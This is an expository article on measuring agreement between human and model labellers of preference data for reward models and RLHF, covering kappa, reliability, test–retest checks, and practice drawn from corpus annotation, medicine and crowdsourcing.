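Kappa can be low even when labellers usually agree. Franzone and colleagues had four language models judge 2,400 AI-written answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Kappa is calculated the same way for models as for people. On the 1,139 answers that attempted the question, the judges agreed 84.3% of the time about whether the answer was faithful to the legal passages supplied with it. Their kappa was only 0.379, though the same rate of agreement would give 0.69 in a balanced task with two options.

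The judges agreed 84.3% of the time, but kappa was only about 0.38 because 86% of the labels were "fully supported". Judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed 74.7% of the time. The judges therefore exceeded chance by 9.6 percentage points out of a possible 25.3. Kappa can still be high when labels are skewed. Chance agreement on whether the answers were legally correct was also 74.7%, but the judges agreed 94.2% of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.771.

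*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats low kappa values of this kind as possible artefacts and also reports raw agreement, to separate them from truly inconsistent judging. This concern has some merit, but the low kappa is also informative. When most answers are faithful, raw agreement mainly shows that the judges recognise faithful answers, while kappa shows whether they pick out the same unfaithful ones. A project meant to catch unfaithful answers needs that information.

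In this case, the disagreements had little effect on the final preference labels. Franzone and colleagues used a fixed rule to derive those labels from the judges' assessments. When they applied the same rule to the other judges' assessments, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed.

Preference labels become skewed if a project records which system won instead of which position won. Suppose two labellers each prefer a new model to an old one in 90% of comparisons, and they agree with each other in 85%. If the project codes the labels by system, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.17. If it codes the same labels by position, with the order randomised, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.70. Gwet's AC1, which is designed to be more stable with skewed data, is 0.82 for the labels coded by system. If a project publishes the full table of counts, readers can calculate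 whichever figure they need.

### How much agreement is enough

Many projects judge their coefficient against a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Metcalf and colleagues use this scale to describe a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 as moderate. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) describes 0.6 to 0.8 as the customary threshold for sufficient agreement in language research.

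These bands deserve little weight. In the example of the old and new models, the same labels count as substantial agreement or fall far below moderate, depending on how the project codes them. The sample is also often too small to place a project in one band. For the 100 comparisons above, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.66, which overlaps the bands on both sides of "moderate". Lee and colleagues estimated a margin of ±0.1 with 50 items and ±0.05 with 400, using a weighted kappa on a five-point scale.

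Setting a target for agreement can also change what the labellers are measuring. Lee and colleagues had pairs of researchers write their own guidelines for rating chatbot replies on appropriateness, information content and human-likeness. Two of the pairs rated 50 replies separately, discussed their disagreements and rated the same 50 again, repeating this until their average kappa reached 0.7. They then did the same with new replies. Both pairs reached the target, but agreement between researchers from different pairs was lower than agreement within a pair, even though all had started from the same definitions. Each pair had made its own rules for difficult cases. Four other pairs discussed their ratings but never rated the same replies twice, and none of them reached 0.7.

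James reports that Wong and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing fixed cut-offs with benchmarks based on replication, in which a project checks whether a second group of labellers reproduces the first group's results. This check would have exposed the differences between Lee and colleagues' pairs. For training a reward model, though, it is more useful to know how often the labels are right.

### From agreement to reliability

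Under strong assumptions, a project can work this out from agreement alone. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and two options, and two equally good labellers are each right with probability $p$, independently of each other. This probability is their *reliability*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives

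$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

At 73% agreement, $2a - 1$ is 0.46 and its square root is 0.68, so $p$, the probability that a labeller is right, is about 0.84. A majority of three such labellers is right when at least two are right, which has probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or about 93%.

| Agreement between two labellers | Kappa, balanced answers | Reliability of one labeller | Reliability of a majority of three |
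|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% | 81% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 84% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% | 99% |

Labels can be fairly accurate even when agreement looks mediocre, because a mistake by either labeller can make the two disagree.

The equation also has a solution below one half. Two people who were each right 16% of the time would also agree on 73% of comparisons, so the project must assume that its experts do better than chance or check them against known answers. The project also cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether two labellers are equally accurate, because one who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 76% of the time would also agree on 73%.

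Variation between comparisons distorts the estimate more. Suppose that both experts know the answer in 46% of comparisons and toss a coin in the other 54%. They agree on all of the comparisons they know and half of the rest, which is again 73%. But each expert is right only 73% of the time, not 84%, and a majority of three does no better, because the majority of three coin tosses is no more accurate than a single toss. If experts do no worse than chance on any comparison, 73% agreement is compatible with an average reliability anywhere between 73% and 84%.

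In the project by Stiennon and colleagues, the most common answer of three labellers matched the researchers' choices somewhat more often than a single label did. This suggests that some comparisons were neither certain nor a coin toss, since taking the most common answer should have made no difference if every comparison had been one or the other.

Agreement between experts doesn't show that their labels are correct if they make the same mistakes. Two experts who always prefer the longer output will agree 100% of the time, no matter how often the longer output is worse.

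### Scoring a single comparison

The coefficients describe a batch of comparisons. Kappa is not meaningful for a single comparison, because chance agreement depends on how often labellers give each answer across the batch. Filtering or weighting individual labels requires a score for each comparison, such as the majority's share of the vote or $P_i$ from Fleiss' kappa.

Metcalf and colleagues instead measure how far the votes are from an even split. They write the vote shares as a list $x$, so that a 4–1 vote is (0.8, 0.2), and compare it with the even split $u$, which is (0.5, 0.5) for two options:

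$$\text{agreement} = c\left(\frac{\lVert x \rVert_2}{\lVert u \rVert_2} - 1\right)$$

The length $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. An even vote makes the ratio 1 and the score 0. A unanimous vote makes the ratio √2, so the bracket is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The paper gives the score's range as 0 to 1 but sets $c$ to √2 − 1, which would give a unanimous vote a score of 0.17. For a unanimous vote to score 1 with two options, $c$ has to be the reciprocal, 1/(√2 − 1), or about 2.41. The table uses this corrected value.

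| Vote of five experts | Majority share | Matching pairs ($P_i$) | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With two options and a fixed number of experts, all three scores rank the comparisons in the same order, so the project can use any of them to select the 100 comparisons with the most agreement. Metcalf and colleagues used their score for this kind of selection, which did not meaningfully improve the trained policies. The choice of score matters a good deal if the project weights comparisons by their scores. A 4–1 vote gets 80% of the weight of a unanimous vote by majority share, but only 40% by distance from an even split.

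The score depends on how ties are counted. Metcalf and colleagues let people prefer either clip, call the two equal or say that they couldn't tell. If all 50 people call the clips equal, they agree completely, and a score calculated over the four possible answers is at its maximum. If each tie instead counts as half a vote for each clip, the same 50 answers produce an even split and a score of 0. The paper uses the score in both ways, to show how far people agreed and how strongly they preferred one clip. A filter meant to keep clear preferences should count ties as half votes, so that clips everyone calls equal score 0.

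A score based on 50 votes is a fairly precise estimate of how the wider population would vote, but one based on five is rough. Suppose 70% of all suitable experts would prefer output A. A panel of five drawn from them will be unanimous 17% of the time, split 4–1 39% of the time and split 3–2 44% of the time. The same comparison could therefore score 1.00, 0.40 or 0.05, depending on who was on the panel.

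### Agreement with oneself

Labellers disagree partly because the same person does not always give the same answer twice. A *test–retest* check measures this by showing a person the same comparison again after a delay. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 judgements with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%).

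Labellers were more consistent when they had originally called one answer "much better" (74% of 46 judgements) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59% of 29). The researchers therefore used only the "much better" comparisons to test their reward model. The pattern is plausible, but with so few judgements the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall figure of 68% is also uncertain by at least 11 percentage points either way. Labellers didn't necessarily reverse their choice in the other 32% of cases, since they could have answered "about the same" the second time.

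Labellers' self-agreement limits how often they can agree with each other. If all answers are independent, two labellers' rate of agreement can't exceed the average of their self-agreement rates. Two experts who each repeat their own choices 68% of the time would therefore agree with each other at most 68% of the time, even if they held the same views. Before attributing low agreement to differences of opinion or expertise, a project should have the same people repeat some comparisons. A project with one expert can measure only self-agreement.

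Labellers can be inconsistent even on easy questions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

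Repeated comparisons can expose guessing and carelessness, but not a stable misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative", while another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Each could repeat all their own answers and still disagree with the other, because they are judging different qualities.

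## How other labelling projects use agreement

Researchers who annotate text have long dealt with different readings of a word such as "helpful" by writing definitions and using disagreements to find gaps in them. Medical specialists discuss cases they disagree on, and crowdsourcing projects collect enough cheap labels to outvote individual mistakes. All three methods need something that can settle a disagreement, such as a definition, a visible sign of disease or a known answer, but some preference comparisons have no equivalent.

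### Text corpora

An annotated corpus is a collection of texts in which people have marked features such as names, events or topics. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) draw on handbooks and earlier projects to recommend a procedure for creating one, which runs in cycles.

1. Experts write guidelines that define each label and try them out on a small pilot sample, preferably one full of difficult cases.
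2. Annotators label a batch of texts independently, and the project measures how far they agree.
3. If agreement is too low, the project clarifies the guidelines, retrains annotators or sends the batch back for correction.
4. Once the quality is good enough, the project adjudicates the remaining disagreements and starts the next batch.

If the guidelines change a lot, annotators may have to relabel earlier batches. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) says two rounds are usually enough to settle the guidelines, and recommends a kappa of at least 0.8 before the main work starts.

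For *PrionNER* (2026), a small corpus of research abstracts on prion diseases, two annotators labelled 20 abstracts, reviewed their disagreements and wrote guidelines. They then divided 247 abstracts between them, and both labelled a further 70. They calculated agreement on these 70 before discussing any of them. After adjudication, these became the test set. Nearly every abstract in the training data had labels from only one annotator.

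Other projects use agreement to decide which items to correct or exclude. For *AIMS.au* (2025), two annotators picked out the relevant sentences in companies' statements on modern slavery, and a third corrected the selections for any statement where the two overlapped too little. In *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), which labels events in Bangla sentences, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.72. They discussed their disagreements, senior annotators checked the results, and the project excluded sentences that were still ambiguous. Quality control removed about 18% of the sentences in all. *GitReq* (2026), a dataset of software requirements, had three or four experts label each text without discussion and excluded 2,152 of 8,454 texts (25%) at this stage. Excluding ambiguous texts makes a corpus cleaner, but also easier than the texts a system will process in use.

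Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to RLHF data in *Value Imprint*, though not to the preferences in it. To find out which human values appear in the texts of a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, they wrote a codebook with seven categories, such as "information seeking" and "empathy and helpfulness". After several rounds of discussion and trial coding, five researchers independently coded the same 200 items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. The team then coded 6,501 items.

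An alpha of 0.85 is high, but the coders only had to identify which value a text expressed, not which of two replies was better. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) note in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* that Anthropic researchers and crowd workers had poor average agreement when they judged replies.

### What high agreement leaves open

High agreement within a team doesn't show that another team could get the same labels from the written guidelines (reproducibility), or that the labels measure what they are meant to measure (validity). Lee and colleagues had pairs of researchers rate chatbot replies and found problems with both.

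The pairs had interpreted the same short definitions differently. When rating information content, one pair considered how specific a reply was, while another considered its length and whether it was factually correct. When rating human-likeness, some pairs ignored the conversation and judged the reply alone, so a reply that copied an earlier line could score highly. Other pairs gave such a reply a low score. No one could tell from the agreement scores which pairs were really measuring human-likeness.

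Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's guidelines to crowd workers, keeping only workers whose average kappa with the researchers was above 0.7 in a trial. On the next 400 replies, workers who used the first pair's guidelines had a kappa of 0.09 for information content, and those who used the second pair's had 0.20. The researchers had averaged 0.7 across the three qualities, so the guidelines apparently left out some of what they had agreed on. Klie and colleagues warn that this can happen when experts run a pilot, because experts can rely on knowledge that other annotators don't have.

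Many labelling projects skip parts of the recommended procedure, or at least don't report them. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. They rated quality management as good or excellent in most of the publications they annotated, but as subpar in 30%. Few publications mentioned training annotators, running a pilot or working in cycles. Many calculated agreement on samples too small to support a conclusion, or gave a coefficient without interpreting it.

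More recent papers have similar gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but their training for only 18.7%, and they released guidelines for 34.1%. Documentation was poorer for tasks where people judged a model's output, the kind closest to preference labelling, than for tasks where they built a dataset. Papers may omit steps that did take place, so these figures are better evidence of what papers report than of what annotation projects do.

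The recommended procedure is also supported by less evidence than its wide endorsement suggests. Klie and colleagues say that few studies have measured how much each step improves the labels, so a project that copies the whole cycle is relying mainly on the experience of earlier projects.

### Specialist panels in medicine

Medical projects usually settle disagreements by a majority vote, a senior doctor's decision or discussion until everyone agrees. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-point scale, and earlier studies had reported kappas of 0.40 to 0.65 between doctors.

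Three retina specialists independently graded a set of photographs, 1,813 of which were clear enough to use. They then reviewed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed on a grade. The consensus differed from the original majority grade on 113 photographs, or 6%, and was more severe on 97 of those.

| Grades before discussion | Share of moderate or worse cases found |
|---|---|
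| Specialist A | 74.6% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% |
| Specialist C | 82.1% |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% |

The percentages are measured against the later consensus, which is treated as correct. Voting was better than relying on any one specialist, but it still missed 25 of the 210 cases that the panel eventually graded moderate or worse. Two specialists who overlook a small lesion will outvote the one who sees it, whereas in a discussion that specialist can point it out. Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and examined why their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, explained 36% of the differences, and marks such as dust on the lens explained another 20%. Other graders can check for both once someone has pointed them out.

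The specialists also began with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began, and they agreed on more precise definitions during their discussions. Some of the 113 changes may reflect a new definition rather than a newly noticed lesion. The panel did not return to photographs on which all three had agreed from the start, so any mistake they all made stayed in the reference grades.

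The researchers trained a model on 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose settings such as image resolution. The new model's area under the curve for detecting moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Krause and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the small adjudicated set. But the new model also had more training images, sharper images and a newer architecture, and they didn't tune an otherwise identical model on majority grades for comparison. They have better evidence that adjudication helps with measurement, because scores against the consensus varied less than scores against the majority grades, which made it easier to tell whether a change had improved the model.

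### When the outcome is known

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues tested experts' labels against what later happened to patients. The labels came from 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who rated the same 60 intensive-care cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each case was described by six variables, such as heart rate and drug doses. The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.38.

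The researchers trained one model on each consultant's labels and applied all 11 models to 2,600 records from a separate dataset. Half the records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there. The models' average pairwise kappa was only 0.26, so a model's rating of how ill a patient was depended a good deal on which consultant's labels it was trained on.

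Taking a majority vote of all 11 consultants didn't solve the problem. A model trained on the majority labels had an F1 score of 0.254, where a prediction counted as correct if the model gave an A to a patient who was discharged or an E to one who died. When the vote included only the consultants whose labels a model could learn well, the score rose to 0.438. The researchers conclude that a project should check whether a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

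The evidence for this advice is weak. Half the patients were discharged, so a model that always answered A would have scored 0.5, better than either vote. Any grade from B to D counted as wrong, so the score partly reflects how readily consultants used the ends of the scale. When the researchers averaged predictions over five hours and counted middle grades more generously, the selective vote did only slightly better than the full one. Consultants whose labels were easier to learn tended to have models that predicted outcomes better under strict scoring, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.64 in two tests, but the correlation was −0.51 under the more generous scoring. With only 60 training cases and 11 consultants, the study provides much stronger evidence that different experts produce different models than it does about which experts to keep.

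Even with outcomes available, the researchers had to decide how a severity grade corresponded to discharge or death, and that decision affected which labels looked best. A gravely ill patient can recover, so a grade of E for a survivor isn't necessarily a mistake.

Large clinical projects often use discussion to train annotators instead of sending every disputed case to a panel. For *GS-BrainText* (2026), a dataset of Scottish brain-scan reports, a team of five, ranging from a medical student to a consultant neurologist, trained on 115 reports and met regularly to discuss difficult cases. On reports with two sets of labels, agreement ranged from F1 scores of 84 to 96 out of 100, depending on the condition and the health board. For each of these reports, the project kept the labels of one annotator, chosen for expertise and consistency. This takes much less work than a panel, but it assumes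 that the more expert annotator is right and gives a less experienced colleague who has noticed something no chance to point it out.

### Crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing projects divide the work among many people online, who usually don't meet. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, an influential computer vision dataset, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers. Discussing disputed items is impractical at this scale, so projects rely on automated checks.

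The first check is a qualification test. Klie and colleagues prefer it to filtering workers by how much of their past work clients accepted, because an earlier study found no clear relation between that record and the quality of their labels. During the main work, the project mixes in control questions with known answers, and retrains or removes workers who get too many wrong. It then collects several labels for each ordinary item and chooses one by vote.

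Suppose each worker answers 20 control questions with two options and needs 15 correct answers to stay. A worker who guesses has a 2% chance of passing, while one who is right 80% of the time has an 80% chance, so the project loses a fifth of workers this accurate. More control questions would separate the two groups better, but the project pays for each one and gets no new labels from it.

Voting can make up for workers who are only moderately accurate. If each worker is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five workers is right 84% of the time and a vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. On a misleading item, adding votes makes the result less accurate. If each worker has a 40% chance of being right, a vote of five is right 32% of the time and a vote of eleven is right 25% of the time.

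Ibrahim and colleagues note that a simple majority vote also treats all workers as equally reliable. Statistical methods can estimate each worker's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and weight the votes accordingly. The Dawid-Skene model, one of the best known, dates from the late 1970s. Few dataset projects seem to use such methods, since Klie and colleagues found only three datasets that reported them.

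A crowd can also agree on a standard that experts don't share. Lee and colleagues cite SummEval, a study of summary quality. Crowd workers in the study agreed reasonably well with one another, and experts agreed well with other experts, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. More crowd labels would have made the estimate of the crowd's opinion more precise, but wouldn't have brought that estimate closer to the experts' opinion.

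### What carries over to preference labels

A project that collects preference labels can copy many of these practices. It can pilot its instructions on difficult comparisons and measure agreement before anyone discusses the answers. Even if it can't afford panels for the training data, it can have one adjudicate a small test set for the reward model. The panel's verdict deserves more weight for some kinds of comparison than for others.

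| Comparison | What could settle a disagreement |
|---|---|
| Two programs written for the same task | Running both on the same tests |
| Two summaries that may contain errors | The original article and a definition of an error |
| Two treatment plans for one patient | The outcome, but only for the plan the doctor follows |
| Two letters of condolence | No agreed test |

A label that prefers one treatment plan to another is harder to check than a diagnosis. Later events can support or contradict a diagnosis, but a patient receives at most one of the two plans. Even if the patient recovers on the preferred plan, the label may be wrong, because the other plan might have worked faster. A clinical trial could compare the plans across many patients, but few preference projects could run a trial for each kind of comparison.

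A codebook helps when labellers disagree because a term is vague. For example, it can define "factual error" so that labellers know what to look for. It can also tell labellers to put accuracy before brevity, but then the project is choosing a standard rather than discovering which answer is better. Another team could choose a different standard without making a mistake. Labellers on each team might then agree closely with their own colleagues, as Lee and colleagues' pairs did, while the two teams' labels train reward models that rank the same answers in opposite orders.

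Discussion has the same limit. If one doctor notices a wrong dose in an answer, the others can check it, much as the retina specialists could check a lesion. If everyone has noticed the same things but some value thoroughness and others brevity, the panel can reach consensus only if people compromise or someone gives way. Gooding and colleagues report that in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, while agreement reached 95% on comparisons that labellers had discussed. The increase could come from spotting errors, persuasion or both.

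Control questions can also lead a project to trust its workers too much. The questions need to be comparisons whose answers nobody would dispute, such as a fluent reply against a garbled one. They help identify workers who aren't reading, but a worker who gets them all right may still be poor at choosing between two good replies.

Projects with experienced labellers need such checks too. Gooding and colleagues worked with six in-house raters who had each judged summaries for at least six months. When the raters chose the best of five summaries on their usual screen, their average kappa was 0.59. The researchers then gave them a new screen, designed with their help, that let them highlight words and rank as many summaries as they liked. On a new batch of articles, kappa for the best summary fell to 0.46, though it was 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The screen, the task and the articles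 all changed at once, so any of them could have contributed to the drop. A preference project that changes its labelling screen should therefore have people relabel some old comparisons on the new screen before it combines the old and new labels.

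## How agreement is used when preference data are collected

Developers who collect preference labels use agreement more often to choose and train labellers than to decide how to handle individual comparisons. A project that used it for both would follow five steps.

1. Choose labellers, partly by how often they agree with the researchers.
2. Calibrate them by having everyone label the same small set and discuss the differences.
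3. Give several labellers the same comparisons without showing them one another's answers.
4. Compute agreement for the whole batch and for each comparison.
5. Keep the comparisons with enough agreement. Collect more labels for the rest, adjudicate them or drop them.

### Choosing labellers

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, lists agreement with other labellers and agreement with experts as two standard criteria for screening labellers. OpenAI's early work shows why agreement with experts matters. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the data-labelling company Scale AI tested freelance workers by mixing the real questions with items on which several trusted labellers had agreed. The workers still agreed with the researchers only 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% on summaries. They were picking the best of four options, so guessing would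 have matched 25% of the time. They also preferred summaries that copied from the original text, and the trained model copied heavily.

For the next summarisation project, in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their labellers. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and paid by the hour, so labellers did not earn more by rushing. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so the two rates are about the same. Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

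OpenAI screened candidate labellers more formally for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues first flagged sensitive texts and ranked answers themselves, then compared the candidates' choices with their own. They looked for at least 75% agreement on both tasks and a score of at least 6 out of 7 for answers the candidates wrote. The cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the selected labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

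For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic spot-checked crowd workers' writing instead of filtering them by agreement. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the AI would also judge its answers well, and checking writing was easier than checking labels. When they measured agreement afterwards, their own choices matched the crowd workers' only about 63% of the time.

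The ten-point difference can't be credited to InstructGPT's screening with confidence, because the two figures come from different tasks, and one compares labellers with each other while the other compares them with researchers. Anthropic's pool of workers also changed during the project, and the researchers expected that its quality had improved.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared highly educated employees who had been through several rounds of annotation training with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and could call a pair equal. They agreed on 70% of the pairs and preferred opposite answers on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called the pair equal and the other didn't.

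Leaving out ties raised the two figures to 77% and 6.5%. These don't add up to 100%, so the count must still include some comparisons that one group called a tie. Where both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one about 92% of the time (77 out of every 83.5). This 92% is the right figure to compare with the 77% from the summarisation project, because that project excluded every comparison that either person called equal. Training therefore seems to have affected whether people saw a difference more than which answer they preferred, at least on these questions.

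*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes some projects in which researchers make a second selection from the labellers they have already chosen. They evaluate these labellers and designate the best performers, for example those with high agreement, as "super raters".

### Calibrating labellers and fixing the question

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) calibrated five professional annotators before the main annotation work for *Reward Lightning*, a method for generating video quickly. The annotators independently rated 200 pilot pairs of videos, discussed their conflicts and repeated the process until agreement stopped changing. Stopping at that point is safer than stopping at a target level of agreement, because a target may have encouraged Lee and colleagues' pairs of researchers to invent private rules. On a separate random sample of 1,000 pairs, the annotators' Fleiss' kappa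 was 0.68 ± 0.03.

Worked examples can partly serve the same purpose for untrained workers. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, hired about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to label clips of simulated agents. The researchers acted as the experts. They compared three versions of their labelling procedure on a driving task in which a car turns left across traffic. In the first, workers saw only a description of the task. The second added five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The third also had a filter that discarded work that scored too low on a small set of questions with expert answers.

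Each addition made the labels more accurate, and the full procedure reached 98% agreement with the experts. Part of the last gain comes from selecting workers, since removing people who disagree with the experts on some questions will usually raise agreement with the same experts on others. Adding examples removed nobody, so its effect is better evidence that workers had learned the standard.

Low agreement can also mean that the question given to annotators needs changing. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a preference dataset about safety, reports that its researchers and annotators disagreed over what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question. They disagreed, for instance, about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should discuss gun control. The researchers concluded that their criteria were too simple, and revising them raised agreement in quality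 checks by about 15%. Over two months of almost daily discussion, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Assuming balanced answers and no ties, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Part of the disagreement over the single preference probably came from people weighing the two qualities differently. Labellers don't have to weigh them when the questions are separate, but the qualities still have to be balanced, and in *Safe RLHF* the developers did this during training.

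### Assigning the same comparisons to several people

A project can measure agreement in a batch by giving a small share of the questions to more than one labeller. OpenAI's 2019 project gave 5% of its questions to five labellers each, and the 2020 project used its shared pool. Stiennon and colleagues also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standard that labellers apply. In most batches they included summaries from the same early model alongside human-written ones, and they found that labellers' preference between the two sources stayed roughly constant over time.

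Filtering individual comparisons by agreement requires more overlap between annotators. HelpSteer2 has enough, with at least three annotators per pair, but OpenAI's two projects do not. A project can reduce the cost of a majority vote by asking two labellers first and a third only if they disagree, since the third vote can't change the result when the first two match. At 73% agreement, this takes an average of 2.27 labels per comparison instead of 3. However, when the first two labellers agree, the project can't tell whether the full vote would have been 3–0 or 2–1.

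Before choosing a filter, a project can estimate how much data it will lose. A unanimous group of three contains three matching pairs of people, while a group that splits two to one contains one. If the average agreement between two labellers is $a$ and there are no ties, the share of comparisons on which all three agree is

$$u = \frac{3a - 1}{2}$$

At the 72% agreement rate in the 2020 training data, three labellers would be unanimous on 58% of comparisons. A filter requiring unanimity would discard the other 42%.

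The project also needs to compute agreement before it removes any labels. Suppose it collects five labels for each comparison and keeps the three that match best, to filter out careless answers. Any five choices between two options include at least three that are the same, so the three remaining labels would always agree, even if all five people had chosen by tossing a coin.

### Keep, relabel, adjudicate or drop

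Projects tend to be stricter about test data than training data. For each labeller, Stiennon and colleagues calculated a confidence threshold above which they expected the labeller to agree with them 80% of the time. They used only labels above the threshold to choose between reward models, but used all the labels for training. Leaving out the labels below the threshold during training generally made the reward model less accurate.

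This difference in treatment makes sense. If the test labels are right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model will score only 84%, and it becomes harder to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. A few thousand clean comparisons may be enough for testing, whereas a training set also needs size and variety. But dropping disputed items makes the test easier, as it does with text corpora, so a high score is little evidence that a model judges close calls well.

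In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used the simplest rule for their test set, which covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote a criterion for each comparison, and three doctoral students independently judged which output met it better. The researchers discarded 23% of items because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the preferences conflicted, leaving 3,725 pairs. The loss from conflict is far below the 42% in the calculation above, probably in part because the students all judged by the same written criterion. The researchers did not have people check the training data this way. They took 248,000 pairs from existing datasets and had a language model write criteria and labels for another 69,000, which three other models then checked.

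*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a test set of 331 groups of two, three or four long research reports written by AI systems. Language models scored the reports first. Three annotators, all with doctorates or studying for them, then ranked each group independently, discussed any differences and discarded the group only if they still couldn't agree. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. The initial 63% understates agreement when compared with the figures for pairs, because two people who rank three reports at random produce the same order only one time in six.

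The researchers also removed groups where people completely contradicted the AI scores. This keeps bad AI labels out of the test, but it also removes cases where the AI judges failed and people could have corrected them. A reward model with the same weaknesses as those judges will therefore score higher on this test than it should.

Cheng and colleagues used different procedures for the two kinds of data. For training, annotators scored each video from 1 to 3 on motion, match to the prompt and visual quality. The researchers combined the scores with a fixed formula that counted the first two qualities double, and they treated a pair as a tie if the totals differed by no more than 1. A one-point lead in visual quality alone was therefore a tie, but a one-point lead in motion alone was enough to win. They dropped pairs with serious faults such as black screens, and discarded all the data from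 any annotator who failed the attention checks hidden among 5% of the pairs. Their five annotators labelled 30,000 of the 64,390 training pairs. Another 17,390 came from an existing dataset, and the remaining 17,000 were labelled by rules, such as that a real video beats a generated one.

To evaluate the finished system, they recruited five other experts, who each voted for a win, a loss or a tie. A review panel decided the result if fewer than three experts agreed, which with five votes and three options happens only when the vote is split 2–2–1.

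OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a lighter form of adjudication. A second labeller often reviewed a completed task in detail, and the first could respond. The review can catch a missed fact, but it doesn't measure agreement, because the reviewer has already seen the first labeller's work.

The *BeaverTails* team accepted or rejected whole batches of labels. Researchers checked a sample and required 90% agreement with their own labels, since they considered 100% neither realistic nor commercially viable for the company supplying the annotators. Because the check uses a sample, it can pass batches that fall below the threshold. For example, if annotators agree with the researchers 88% of the time and the sample has 100 items, the batch will pass about a third of the time.

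At the largest scale, developers have replaced most agreement between people with agreement between models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained on 26 million of them. People verified a small "gold" set under a protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and test code by running it. The researchers used the gold set to validate their reward models, and trained on "silver" labels from language models.

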